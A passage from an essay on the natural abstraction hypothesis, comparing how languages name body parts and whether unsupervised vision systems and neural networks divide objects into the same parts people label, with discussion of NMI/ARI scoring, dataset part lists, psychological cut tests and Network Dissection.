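| Jahai | bliŋ | prbɛr | cyas |

Two places to cut allow four possible schemes, and all four exist. Czech has a coarser version of each of the other schemes, and Jahai has a finer one. But English and Gurindji have the same resolution, with two words each, and neither scheme can be turned into the other only by splitting or only by merging. So the reply is wrong in its simplest form. It still holds if languages share a stock of possible boundaries and each uses some of them.

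A theory that allows all four schemes still rules some things out. For example, no language should have a basic word for the stretch from the middle of the forearm to the middle of the hand. Devylder and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They filmed people as they coloured, and 26 of the 30 Indonesian speakers paused at the wrist while colouring in *tangan*, even though the word also covers the area beyond it. None of the 90 people in the study, who also included French and Japanese speakers, stopped in the middle of the forearm. Devylder and colleagues infer that Indonesian speakers mentally divide the limb at the wrist. The pauses could also have another explanation, such as the drawing getting narrower there. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people lack a concept because they lack a word for it. Anna Wierzbicka goes further in *Bodies and their parts*, arguing that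 every language expresses the concepts "body" and "part".

The words for elbow-and-heel and head-and-knee are better explained as names for kinds of part than as names for single parts. An elbow and a heel are both bony corners, and a word for both resembles the English "digit", which covers fingers and toes without implying that they form a single part. If these words did name single parts, they would count against the reply, since no change of resolution would merge parts that don't touch.

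The cheek is a more serious problem because it has no sharp boundary. If Okinawans colour in a smaller cheek than their neighbours do, the difference can't come from choosing among shared boundaries. The cheek looks more like the continuum that Wentworth's reply rules out, and as the 2023 critics noted, no theorem shows that natural abstractions are discrete. A defender could say that people agree on the centre of the cheek and are vague about its edges. Colour may be similar. Majid describes a survey of 110 languages in which people's best examples of colours clustered together, while the boundaries depended on which other colour words a language had. This defence is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the concept itself is precise.

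The reply also needs to explain why languages draw the boundaries they do. Brown suggests that sleeves and gloves make the hand more distinct from the arm. In the higher latitudes of the sample, about 21% of languages use one word for both, compared with 52% nearer the equator. But nearly all Slavic and Baltic languages merge hand and arm despite their speakers' cold winters, while almost every Australian language separates them, including those in the tropics. Hunter-gatherers speak 46 of the 72 languages that merge finger and hand, and Brown suggests that rings, which farmers wear more often, make fingers more distinct. Brown admits that the evidence about rings is mostly anecdotal. We would also need to know how many of the other 521 languages are spoken by hunter-gatherers.

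The naming data count against the strong reading if it means that everyone's ordinary words refer to the same parts. They fit the weak reading well where the body has joints or edges, and less well elsewhere. A network's failure to find the nape is therefore much weaker evidence against natural abstractions than a failure to find the eye.

### Who wrote the part lists

The image datasets that researchers use to score networks don't sample this variation, because a research team fixed each list of parts before annotators marked them. Three well-known datasets divide birds differently. The Caltech list uses field-guide names like "crown" and "nape". PASCAL-Part, which Xianjie Chen and colleagues released in 2014, outlines parts in photographs of 20 everyday categories. Its 13 bird parts include a neck and feet, which the Caltech list lacks, but only a single torso where Caltech has a back,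 breast and belly. For some categories, such as boats, Chen and colleagues found no consistent set of parts and outlined only the whole object. PartImageNet, which Ju He and colleagues released in 2022, sorts 158 ImageNet classes into 11 broad groups and gives each group one short list of parts. The list for birds is head, body, wings, feet and tail.

PartNet, by Kaichun Mo and colleagues (2019), covers three-dimensional models of furniture and other household objects. For each category, Mo and colleagues wrote a template that divides the whole object into smaller and smaller parts. Annotators worked down the template by answering questions about each model.

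There is little published evidence on how well annotators agree. PASCAL-Part and PartImageNet appear to have been released without agreement scores. Wah and colleagues measured how widely workers' clicks scattered around each bird part. For PartNet, Mo and colleagues had several people annotate some of the same 3D models, then revised the templates where annotators confused one label with another. This made the labels more consistent, but the final agreement comes partly from removing distinctions on which people disagreed. For these checks, neither group asked people to divide an unlabelled bird or chair into parts of their own choosing.

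## Do vision systems that search for parts find the ones people label?

Vision systems that search for parts largely find the ones people label in birds, and the agreement has improved a lot since 2021. The agreement is weaker for collections that mix birds with cars and snakes, where the usual scores can be high even when a system finds no parts.

### Two scores

Both scores compare two groupings of the same pixels, one by human label and one by the system's region.

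Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a pixel's region tells us about its label. Let U be the labels and V the regions. H(U) is our uncertainty about a pixel's label, in bits, and H(U | V) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its region. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(U; V). Then

NMI = I(U; V) / ½[H(U) + H(V)]

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated groupings score 0. The scores change slightly when some researchers divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies instead, as in *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025).

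The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of pixels. Let P be the number of pairs that share a label, Q the number that share a region, A the number that share both, and N the number of all pairs. Chance alone would make A about E = P·Q/N. Then

ARI = (A − E) / (½[P + Q] − E)

Agreement no better than chance scores about 0, and anything worse is negative.

Suppose people label four of eight pixels "head" and the other four "body". One model splits each part into two pairs of pixels. Another model matches the labels except that it puts one head pixel with the body.

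| | Splits each part in two | Misplaces one head pixel |
|---|---|---|
| H(U), labels | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| H(V), regions | 2 bits | 0.95 bits |
| I(U; V) | 1 bit | 0.55 bits |
| **NMI** | **0.67** | **0.56** |
| P, pairs sharing a label | 12 | 12 |
| Q, pairs sharing a region | 4 | 13 |
| A, pairs sharing both | 4 | 9 |
| E, expected by chance | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| **ARI** | **0.36** | **0.49** |

The splitting model ranks higher on NMI because it never mixes head with body, but lower on ARI because it separates eight of the twelve pairs of pixels that share a label. Either score alone wouldn't show whether a model had divided the parts more finely or misplaced a pixel, and only a misplaced pixel is a disagreement about where the head ends.

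### The throat problem

Researchers usually multiply both scores by 100. They began using these scores for parts because Choudhury and colleagues found a flaw in the earlier test, keypoint regression. In that test, researchers find the centre of each discovered region, fit a linear formula that uses those centres to predict the points people clicked, and report the average error as a percentage.

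Choudhury and colleagues tested a fake system that was given only the position of the bird's throat. Its error over the whole Caltech bird dataset was 12.1%, slightly better than the 12.6% of SCOPS, the best earlier system trained without species labels. A system by Huang and Li that used species labels reached 11.6%. A bird's parts keep roughly the same arrangement, so one accurate point is enough to estimate where the rest are. A system with one good region and three random ones could therefore have beaten SCOPS.

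The throat did badly on the new scores. Counting only points on the bird, its NMI was 11.6 and its ARI was −16.2, compared with 39.1 and 17.9 for SCOPS.

Including the background raises the score considerably. Choudhury and colleagues' system, dividing fashion photographs into four regions, scored an ARI of 90.6 over the whole picture but 46.6 on the person alone. Separating a person from a plain background is easy, and it accounts for most of the pixel pairs that ARI compares.

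### What the 2021 system assumed

The most basic of Choudhury and colleagues' four training penalties is the one for mixed content. If f(u) is the pretrained network's vector at pixel u, and z(k) is the average vector in region k, the penalty is

Σ over regions k, Σ over pixels u in region k, of ‖f(u) − z(k)‖²

K-means is also designed to minimize this quantity. The colour penalty has the same form, with the pixel's colour in place of its vector. The comparison across photographs pulls the average vectors of matching regions together and pushes those of different regions apart. The remaining penalty applies to regions that don't follow a warp.

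With four regions, and counting only points on the bird, the full system scored 46.0 NMI and 21.0 ARI. Plain k-means on a pretrained network's vectors scored 34.9 and 14.7. The special training clearly helped, but clustering alone reached about three quarters of the full system's NMI. On PASCAL-Part, where Choudhury and colleagues trained a separate four-region model for each category, k-means had a slightly higher NMI than the full system for cars (38.4 against 36.8) and bicycles (35.2 against 34.8).

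Without human labels and outlines, the scores dropped only slightly, to 42.7 and 20.0, with DINO, a label-free network that learns by giving similar outputs to different views of the same photograph. With an older label-free network, they fell to 31.9 and 14.9. So success without human labels depends a lot on what the pretrained network has learned.

Choudhury and colleagues also removed the penalties one at a time, keeping the other settings the same for birds and clothes. The table gives NMI and ARI for four regions, without the background.

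| Penalty removed | Birds | Fashion photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 / 21.0 | 44.8 / 46.6 |
| Similar vectors within a region | 29.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 40.0 |
| Same region alike across photographs | 41.3 / 19.0 | 39.0 / 40.1 |
| Even colour | 38.5 / 17.9 | 31.3 / 25.2 |
| Regions follow warps | 29.3 / 11.2 | 41.5 / 42.7 |

No single cue recovers human parts in both the fashion photographs and the bird images. On the fashion photographs, where the system found hair, skin, upper garment and lower garment, removing the colour penalty nearly halved the ARI. For birds, the penalties on vectors within a region and on warps mattered most. Choudhury and colleagues explain that people define a bird's parts by shape, function and movement, which the pretrained vectors capture better than colour does.

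### Finding parts by telling species apart

In *PDiscoNet*, van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outlines with species labels. Their network had to name the species using only a fixed number of regions. They required each region to be compact, to differ from the others, to follow the object when the picture moves, and to appear somewhere in each batch of photographs. During training they randomly deleted whole regions so that the network couldn't rely on the head alone.

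PDiscoNet scored 56.9 NMI and 38.1 ARI on the Caltech birds with 16 regions. With four regions it scored 37.8 and 15.3, below the 43.5 and 19.6 that Choudhury and colleagues' system gets when the background is counted.

The regions that best matched human parts were not the best for telling bird species apart. With eight regions, van der Klis and colleagues got their best part scores when they deleted 90% of the regions at each step. Compared with deleting half, this raised ARI from 27.0 to 34.6 but lowered the share of birds that the network classified correctly from 86.7% to 83.3%.

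Assuming that parts are compact works for a bird's belly but not for a snake's body or a spread wing. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) replaced that assumption with a penalty on how much the region map changes from one position to the next. The penalty discourages ragged borders and scattered specks, but allows a region to be any size and to have several separate pieces. *PDiscoFormer* also used a newer version of DINO. With 16 regions on the Caltech birds, the scores rose to 73.4 NMI and 55.8 ARI.

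PartImageNet is harder because it mixes 11 broad groups of objects. On its segmentation version, with 41 regions, PDiscoFormer scored 44.9 NMI and 60.0 ARI. PDiscoNet scored 27.9 and 40.0 when Aniraj and colleagues gave it the same pretrained network.

The looser shape rule worked only with a good pretrained network. On a different split of PartImageNet, with 25 regions, PDiscoFormer scored 44.7 and 59.3 with DINO but only 13.9 and 27.6 with an older network trained on ImageNet's labels. If researchers don't supply information about where parts end through an assumption about shape, it has to come from the pretrained network.

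On the same split, the two scores rank two versions of PDiscoNet in opposite orders. With eight regions, the original scored 27.1 NMI and 8.8 ARI, and the version with the newer pretrained network scored 19.3 NMI and 34.7 ARI. We would have to look at the pictures to decide which one found better parts.

### Restoring hidden patches

Xia and colleagues trained their 2025 system without outlines or species labels. The system hides 90% of a photograph's patches, then tries to redraw each one from the visible patches and a summary of the region it belongs to. If it assigned a patch of sail to the hull's region, it would probably redraw the patch badly, so training pushes the regions to match the object's visible boundaries.

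With 16 regions, this method scored 79.0 NMI and 66.6 ARI on the Caltech birds, the best of any system in this line of work. On the segmentation version of PartImageNet, with 50 regions, it scored 55.1 NMI and 73.5 ARI, against 44.1 and 60.1 for PDiscoFormer. I think this is stronger evidence of convergence than the PDiscoFormer results, because the system received no species or object labels. Some human knowledge could still have got in through VGG-19, the network Xia and colleagues used to compare the redrawn picture with the original, since researchers normally train it on ImageNet's human categories.

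The newest systems do less training or use more units. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained no network in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*. They traced the blurry edges of earlier results to the square patches in which DINO processes a picture. Of 26,459 patches on objects, 21.9% contained pixels from more than one human-labeled part, and the closer a patch was to a boundary, the less clearly its vector belonged to either side. Their system, Part-DINO, cuts the photograph into several hundred small pieces along lines of sharp contrast, averages DINO's vectors within each piece, and clusters the averages.

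With 16 regions on the Caltech birds, Part-DINO scored 65.5 NMI and 46.0 ARI, compared with 56.9 and 35.1 for clustering the square patches. When Rawlekar and colleagues drew the boundaries using DINO's vectors instead of changes in brightness, NMI fell to 56.4. So DINO's vectors help decide which pieces belong together, but changes in brightness locate the boundaries better.

The next table gives NMI and ARI for the Caltech birds. The systems used different human inputs, so it is only a rough ranking.

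| System | Human labels or outlines | 4 regions | 16 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Bird outlines, ImageNet labels | 43.5 / 19.6 | not reported |
| Van der Klis and colleagues | Species labels | 37.8 / 15.3 | 56.9 / 38.1 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | Species labels | 58.1 / 25.1 | 73.4 / 55.8 |
| Xia and colleagues | No outlines or species labels | 58.9 / 33.7 | 79.0 / 66.6 |
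| Rawlekar and colleagues | Outlines from a segmentation model | 53.9 / 23.0 | 65.5 / 46.0 |

Because they rest on clicks, these scores say little about whether a region's edge is in the right place.

### A thousand concepts instead of sixteen

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) gave their system a dictionary of 1,024 concepts shared across all photographs, with at most 16 in any one photograph. The system assigns exactly one concept to each position, then must reconstruct DINO's overall summary of the photograph from the concepts, their positions and a short code for how each one looks. It uses no class labels, outlines or text.

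On PartImageNet, DisParQ scored 69.8 NMI and 62.3 ARI, but we can't compare these numbers with the earlier ones because Pardyl and colleagues replaced each concept with the human part it most often covered before scoring. In the eight-pixel example, this step would give the splitting model a perfect score, since both halves of the head would become "head". The model with the misplaced pixel would score the same as before. This helps if we want to forgive finer divisions, but a model with a separate region for every pixel would also score perfectly, and 1,024 concepts is a lot for about 40 labels.

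The procedure affects the scores substantially. Pardyl and colleagues measured 48.4 NMI and 37.9 ARI for a PDiscoFormer model with 50 regions, while Aniraj and colleagues had measured 44.1 and 60.1 on their version of PartImageNet. The evaluations also prepared the photographs differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the replacement step.

Pardyl and colleagues also ran a test that requires no list of parts. They showed 120 people examples of a concept and asked which of four regions in a new photograph matched it. People chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ's concepts and 60% and 53% of the time for those of two other systems. Guessing would give 25%. People can usually pick up DisParQ's concepts from examples.

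### Many categories, and three dimensions

*PartDistillation* (Cho, Krähenbühl and Ramanathan, 2023) covers a much wider range of objects. It starts with a model trained on human-drawn examples to outline whole objects. Within each outline, it clusters the model's pixel vectors into candidate parts. It then groups similar candidates across photographs of the same category and trains a new model on the result. Cho and colleagues found that this new model transferred to unfamiliar part datasets better than models trained on human part labels did. That suggests that the labels in any one dataset are partly specific to it, as we would expect from the three different lists of bird parts.

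In *Learning Shape Abstractions by Assembling Volumetric Primitives* (2017), Tulsiani and colleagues trained a network to rebuild three-dimensional models of chairs from a few boxes, without any part labels. The same box tended to play the same role from chair to chair, such as the seat or the back. These roles match human parts well, and the match doesn't depend on colour or texture. But seats and backs are roughly box-shaped, so a system that can only use boxes is likely to find them. The restriction to boxes resembles Biederman's theory that people recognize objects from simple volumes, and it would suit chairs better than birds.

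### A high score without any parts

PartImageNet's labels specify both the part and the kind of thing it belongs to, so a bird's head and a quadruped's head have different labels, even though people call both heads. This has a strange effect on the scores.

Suppose a collection contains ten kinds of animal in equal numbers, and each animal has a head, body, legs and tail of equal size. There are then 40 labels. One model recognizes the kind of animal and paints the whole animal in a single colour, without dividing it at all. Another model finds the head, body, legs and tail perfectly, but uses the same four regions for every kind. Leaving out the background, we get:

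| | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts animals by kind, finds no parts | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Finds every part, ignores kinds | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The model that finds no parts gets the better result on both scores. Real systems can have a milder form of this problem. Van der Klis and colleagues found that PDiscoNet used one region for the heads of mammals and birds, and another for those of reptiles and amphibians. They reasonably present this as a sign of consistency, but under the labels, each shared region is a mixture of different parts.

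Something similar may have happened when Xia and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps regions distinct in meaning. With eight regions on PartImageNet, NMI rose from 33.5 to 55.7 and ARI from 65.1 to 76.5, but the system merged different parts and sometimes outlined only the whole object. Xia and colleagues kept the penalty because a system that doesn't divide objects into parts has failed at the task, whatever its score. They don't explain why the scores rose. The system may have sorted objects by kind, or it may have gotten credit for separating objects from the background.

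Scores on PartImageNet are therefore weaker evidence about parts than scores on the Caltech birds, where every photograph shows the same kind of object.

### What people supply

Most of these papers call their systems "unsupervised" or "weakly supervised", meaning they were trained without part labels. People still make several decisions that affect which parts the systems find.

People often choose which category of object a system is given. If a collection contains only birds, whatever recurs across the photographs is probably a piece of a bird. Part-DINO builds a separate set of regions for each category. Xia and colleagues' system shares its regions across categories, and it did worse when they gave each category four regions of its own. Its NMI on the segmentation version of PartImageNet fell from 55.1 to 47.6.

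Many systems also receive an outline of the object, and the quality of the outline can matter more than the method. On one split of PartImageNet, with eight regions, an early method that clusters DINO's vectors scored 19.2 NMI and 7.6 ARI. Rawlekar and colleagues reran it with outlines from SAM 3, a large segmentation model, and got 32.9 NMI and 54.8 ARI. They also used a newer version of DINO, so the outlines may not explain the whole increase.

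Someone has to set the number of regions. Going from four to 16 raised PDiscoFormer's NMI on birds from 58.1 to 73.4. For flowers, two regions cleanly separated the calyx from the petals, and more regions tended to subdivide these. Aniraj and colleagues noticed that the number of regions used for each broad group in PartImageNet hardly changed as they raised the total from eight to 50, which is some sign that objects themselves limit the number. But the penalty on changes between neighbouring positions also discourages unnecessary cuts, so this could be an effect of the training.

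The training penalties are another human choice, and small changes to them can greatly reduce NMI. A rule that suits one collection can prevent a model from finding the parts in another. Xia and colleagues tried an older rule that requires every region to appear in every photograph. No object in PartImageNet has all 50 parts, and NMI fell from 55.1 to 1.9. With an older compactness rule, it was 17.3.

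Researchers often choose the methods and settings that agree best with the human labels. Xia and colleagues compared seven proportions of hidden patches on PartImageNet, with 50 regions. NMI was 45.5 when they hid half of the patches, 55.1 at 90% and 43.4 when they hid all of them, so they chose 90%. Pardyl and colleagues report that they used evaluation labels to select the best versions of some competing systems, though they selected their own training checkpoints without labels. Van der Klis and colleagues were more careful in one respect, because they tuned PDiscoNet on a held-out portion of the bird training photographs and then kept the same settings for faces and PartImageNet.

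Because of this selection, a published score measures how well the best of many attempts matched the parts people label. The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer to a prediction about how often a system built without reference to those parts would match them, which the score doesn't measure.

### Typical mismatches

Some low scores come from dividing an image into parts that people also recognise, but at a coarser level than the labels. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with five labelled points around the eyes, nose and mouth. When van der Klis and colleagues clustered DINO's vectors into four regions, NMI was 1.4 and ARI was 0.01, about as bad as chance. The pictures show that the clustering had usually put the whole face, and so all five points, in one region and used the others for things like hair and clothing. PDiscoNet, which was trained to tell the celebrities apart,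 divided the face and scored 76.0 and 69.5.

Boundaries cause a different kind of mismatch. Part-DINO misses a boundary where two parts have similar brightness, and can invent one at the edge of a shadow. A bird's crown and forehead are often the same colour, so neither brightness nor Hoffman and Richards's geometric rule would help find the line between them. By contrast, a boundary at the edge of a shadow is a mistake, because the shadow's position depends on the sun.

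Some regions cover different parts on different kinds of animal. In a version of PDiscoFormer that left DINO unchanged, one region covered the face of a bear or an alligator but only the snout of a dog or a leopard. No single word describes the region in all four animals. Inconsistency in the system is a simpler explanation than a concept that people lack, because the region became easier to interpret when training could adjust a few of DINO's inputs.

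In the oddest case, PDiscoFormer divided a bird into four regions and put the beak and legs in the same one. These don't touch, and people wouldn't call them one part. Both are mostly bare of feathers, though, so the region may represent a kind of surface, much as a word for both elbow and heel may name a kind of bony corner. NMI and ARI don't measure this similarity. If workers had clicked equally often on the beak, legs and forehead, merging the beak with the legs would lower both scores exactly as much as merging it with the forehead.

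## Do networks divide objects where people do when nobody asks them for parts?

A system built to find parts will return some, whether or not the underlying network relies on them. Psychologists have a test that doesn't ask for parts. They cut a shape in two, either where two natural parts meet or somewhere else, and measure how different each cut copy seems from the original. If a viewer already represents the shape as two natural parts, a cut between them should make the copy seem less different than a cut elsewhere.

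### Cutting at the joint

In *Early computation of part structure*, Xu and Singh (2002) tested whether people divide shapes into parts without being asked to. One of their shapes looked like a bar attached to an oval. The natural cut separated the bar from the oval at the inward corners, where Hoffman and Richards's rule puts a boundary, and the unnatural cut went through the middle of the bar. Both cuts had the same length and direction and divided the area in the same proportions. Twelve people searched displays of 10 or 20 shapes for the only one that was cut. On average, they took 86 milliseconds longer to find it when the cut was natural than when it was unnatural. The difference was 49 milliseconds for an unfamiliar shape with smooth curves instead of corners.

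Another twelve people searched for a shape with one kind of cut among shapes with the other. They easily found an unnaturally cut shape among naturally cut ones, with each extra bar-and-oval shape in the display adding only about 5.5 milliseconds to the search time. In the reverse search, each extra shape added 19.3 milliseconds. Xu and Singh attribute the difference to human vision automatically separating the bar from the oval. A shape cut through the bar therefore has three pieces and stands out among shapes with two.

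A simpler explanation for some of this is that the corners beside a natural cut make the cut harder to see. A test without any cuts would therefore help, and one exists.

### The part processing index

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, applied both kinds of test to neural networks. Their main example was VGG-16, which learned to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They gave it an intact shape, a copy with a natural cut and a copy with an unnatural cut. At each layer they measured the distance between the activations for the intact shape and those for each copy. If d_n is the distance to the naturally cut copy and d_u the distance to the unnaturally cut one, then

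part processing index = (d_u − d_n) / (d_u + d_n)

For example, distances of 6 for the unnatural cut and 4 for the natural one give an index of 0.2. A positive index matches human perception, and an index of zero means the two distances are equal.

In VGG-16 the index rose above zero in the middle layers, then fell below zero in the later ones, where the natural cut changed the activations more than the unnatural cut did. The index didn't fall this way in a copy of the network with random weights, so training seems to have caused the reversal. The reason may be that the trained network is sensitive to local detail. In another experiment, Jacob and colleagues found that it responded more to small shapes than to the large shape they formed. A cut at a joint alters sharp inward corners, which a cut through a plain stretch of bar doesn't affect.

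The human value of the index is less reliable than its sign. Jacob and colleagues computed distance as the reciprocal of the search time added by each extra shape. When the display contained a cut bar-and-oval shape among uncut ones, each extra shape added 2.5 milliseconds for natural cuts and 0.2 for unnatural cuts, which gives an index of about 0.85. For the smooth shape, the added times were 1.2 and 1.6 milliseconds, which give about −0.14, even though people were slower to find the natural cut. All four added times are so close to zero that their reciprocals are unreliable. The overall delays of 86 and 49 milliseconds are better evidence that people represent natural parts.

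### Parts without a cut

For the test without cuts, Jacob and colleagues used seven shapes that could each be divided into two natural parts or two unnatural ones. They recombined the natural parts into 49 objects, did the same with the unnatural parts, and asked which parts better explained the distances between whole objects. For an object made of parts A and B and another made of C and D, they used the formula

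d(AB, CD) = s(A, C) + s(B, D) + x(A, D) + x(B, C) + w(A, B) + w(C, D) + constant

The s terms compare parts in the same position, the x terms compare parts in opposite positions, and the w terms depend on the two parts within one object. Jacob and colleagues estimated these terms from 492 pairs of objects in each set. They then correlated the formula's predictions with the actual distances among the original seven shapes (21 pairs). The natural part advantage is the correlation using natural parts minus the correlation using unnatural ones.

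People show this advantage. The human data come from Pramod and Arun (2016), who found in *Object attributes combine additively in visual search* that a sum of simple terms accurately explains how different two objects look, and that how the objects are divided into parts affects the terms that compare contours. VGG-16 showed little or no advantage in most layers. The advantage appeared briefly in some later layers, but the random network showed a similar pattern.

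The two tests also point to different layers of VGG-16 as the ones that might represent natural parts. The index was positive in the middle layers but had turned negative by around the point where the natural part advantage appeared. We would expect a layer that represented natural parts to do well on both tests, so neither temporary rise is strong evidence of such a layer.

Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer, which the network uses to classify the picture. The natural-parts effect was absent from that layer in VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and in the random version of VGG-16. The five trained networks did show other human-like effects. For example, left-right mirror images were closer together than upside-down ones, and distances between lines depended on the relative difference in length. Distances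 between activations can therefore reveal human-like perception, so the missing effect for parts is not a general failure of the method.

The result is still narrow. All five networks are feedforward, so information passes through them once without looping back, and they learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. Jacob and colleagues suggest that natural parts might emerge if the task required them. The cut test used one shape and the other test used seven, all artificial. Jacob and colleagues reply that people respond sensibly to such shapes, often without having seen them before. That is true, but those people had spent years handling real objects and looking at drawings.

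### Newer networks

In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024), two of the same researchers and a new colleague tested 32 networks for 15 properties of human or monkey vision, but natural parts were not one of them.

One result from Rajesh and colleagues does bear on how far the 2021 failure generalizes. When small shapes form a large one, such as a circle made of little squares, people notice a change in the large shape more than a change in the small ones. None of the five trained networks in the 2021 study showed this effect. Rajesh and colleagues found it at close to human strength in plain vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and let each patch use information from all the others. Sensitivity to natural parts could likewise appear in designs that the 2021 study didn't test. But newer designs aren't more human-like in every way.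 Vision transformers trained on ImageNet lacked the sensitivity to relative length that the older networks had, and no network showed all 15 properties.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) studied how the arrangement of pieces affects recognition. They generated pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square patches in different positions, so that one looks like a wolf, for example, and the other like an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both, which would happen about 1.2% of the time by guessing among the nine possible categories.

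Of the 86 models Doshi and colleagues tested, the best were transformers trained without labels or to match pictures with text, and the top scores approached human performance. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures and text, scored 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The base version of DINOv2, the successor to DINO, scored 61.1%. When the researchers restricted a middle layer of DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. When they allowed only more distant patches, it hardly changed. BagNet, which uses only small areas of the picture, scored near chance, so the other models probably weren't relying on cues at the seams between squares.

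These models clearly use the arrangement of an object's pieces, but the pieces were squares on a grid, and a square can contain half an ear and some background. A model could recognize an elephant from how the squares are arranged without representing the trunk as a unit.

The images for a more direct test already exist. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) included a set called Decomposition in *MindSet*, a free collection of 30 psychological experiments for neural networks. The set was inspired by Jacob and colleagues' study and contains familiar and unfamiliar two-part objects with natural and unnatural breaks. But Biscione and colleagues did not use Decomposition when they tested 15 more recent networks on nine of the other experiments. One of the nine was based on the finding that people notice a change in how two parts relate to each other more than a shift that keeps the relation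 the same. The networks did not share this sensitivity.

Biscione and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect in each network, whereas Jacob and colleagues had used the last fully connected layer. Under Biscione's looser rule, VGG-16 might have passed the cut test because of its middle layers. Anyone running the test on newer models should therefore choose the layer in advance.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with questions about images. One of its 51 tests was *Decomposition*. On average, the models slightly outperformed people at recognizing objects but did much worse on tests of how visual elements group together. Their answers depend on the wording of the question and on how well the language side of the model uses the visual side, so they aren't evidence about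 distances between activations. Nobody appears to have published a test of natural cuts on the activations of DINOv2, SigLIP or similar models.

### Nameable parts in the brain

Brain recordings offer another way to check whether people divide objects into parts without being asked. In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) used recordings from 15 people who looked at 92 pictures of faces, bodies and objects while watching for an occasional paper clip. Magnetoencephalography measured the magnetic fields of their brain activity every few milliseconds. Other volunteers had described the pictures with words for colours, textures, shapes, parts and categories.

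Jozwik and colleagues measured how much the brain's responses differed between each pair of pictures. They tried to predict these differences from the volunteers' labels and from the layers of two networks, CORnet-Z and CORnet-R. To find out what each source added, they removed it and measured how much worse the predictions became.

In early visual areas, the networks predicted responses better than the labels did, starting 66 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In higher visual areas, the labels predicted responses better, starting at 146 milliseconds, and adding the networks did not improve the labels' predictions. When Jozwik and colleagues combined the networks with the labels for parts, specific categories and basic-level categories, only the part and basic-level labels contributed uniquely. This fits Tversky and Hemenway's finding that parts are especially prominent in people's descriptions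 of basic-level categories.

This suggests that the human brain represents something about parts that these networks don't. It is weaker evidence about where the brain or the networks divide an object, because a part label records only whether a picture contains a part, such as an eye. The "eye" label also helps to separate faces from everything else, since 24 of the 92 pictures were human or animal faces. Both networks, like Jacob and colleagues', had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, although CORnet-R has loops within its layers.

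### Why part discovery can still succeed

Choudhury and colleagues' system and its successors recovered many parts found in human taxonomies from pretrained networks. Those networks could still fail the cut test, because a network's activations can contain information that has little effect on the distances between them.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, the first responding to corners and edges and the second responding when a cut breaks up a natural part. The intact shape gives (0, 0), the natural cut gives (5, 0) and the unnatural cut gives (3, 2). The distances from the intact shape are 5 for the natural cut and about 3.6 for the unnatural one, so the index is about −0.16. With the second number alone, the distances would be 0 and 2, and the index would be 1, the highest possible value. A part-finding system that learns to rely on the second number could do well even though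 the layer as a whole fails the test.

Researchers often extract such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes separated objects from their backgrounds in natural photographs with 96.6% to 98.2% accuracy for all 22 transformers tested. This accuracy shows that the information was available in the activations, but not how much the networks rely on it.

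This can't be the whole explanation, because plain k-means also did fairly well on birds, and it involves no training for learning which numbers to weight more heavily. But k-means compares patches, while the cut test compares whole pictures. Patches of wing can resemble each other more than they resemble patches of tail, so k-means can group them even though a gap at the wing joint changes the activations only as much as a gap anywhere else.

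Wentworth's convergence claim requires different minds to both learn and use the same summaries. Part discovery is mainly evidence about what networks have learned. The cut test is better evidence of what they use, but it isn't conclusive, since a network could use information about a wing in its middle layers to recognize a bird and discard that information before the last layer. A better test would remove the wing information from a middle layer and check whether the network still recognizes the bird.

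## What do the concept dictionaries of vision models contain besides human categories?

Researchers who score a network against a list of parts can find only what is on the list. To learn what else the network contains, they have to examine its units and identify what each one responds to.

### One word per neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early large attempt, still relied on a list of human labels. It compared single neurons in image networks with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, it marked the 0.5% of image positions where the neuron was most active, then divided the area that these positions shared with a label by the total area that the two covered. If the best label scored above 0.04, the neuron counted as a detector for it. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size pass if they share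 about 8% of their area, although two regions that each cover 0.5% of the images would share only about 0.5% of their area by chance.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Raters accepted a description for 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer. The automatic label also satisfied them for 71% of those 194, or a little over half of the layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sorts the 194 neurons into 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. Parts may be rare because whole objects, such as beds and stoves, are more useful for recognizing a scene.

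The other 62 neurons are harder to interpret. Some may respond to a jumble of things, and others to something people have no word for. A fixed list of concepts can't distinguish these cases. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it matches a human concept missing from the list, and a neuron that matched a concept people lack would score just as badly. One neuron in another network responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, a category that has no name but is easy enough to understand.

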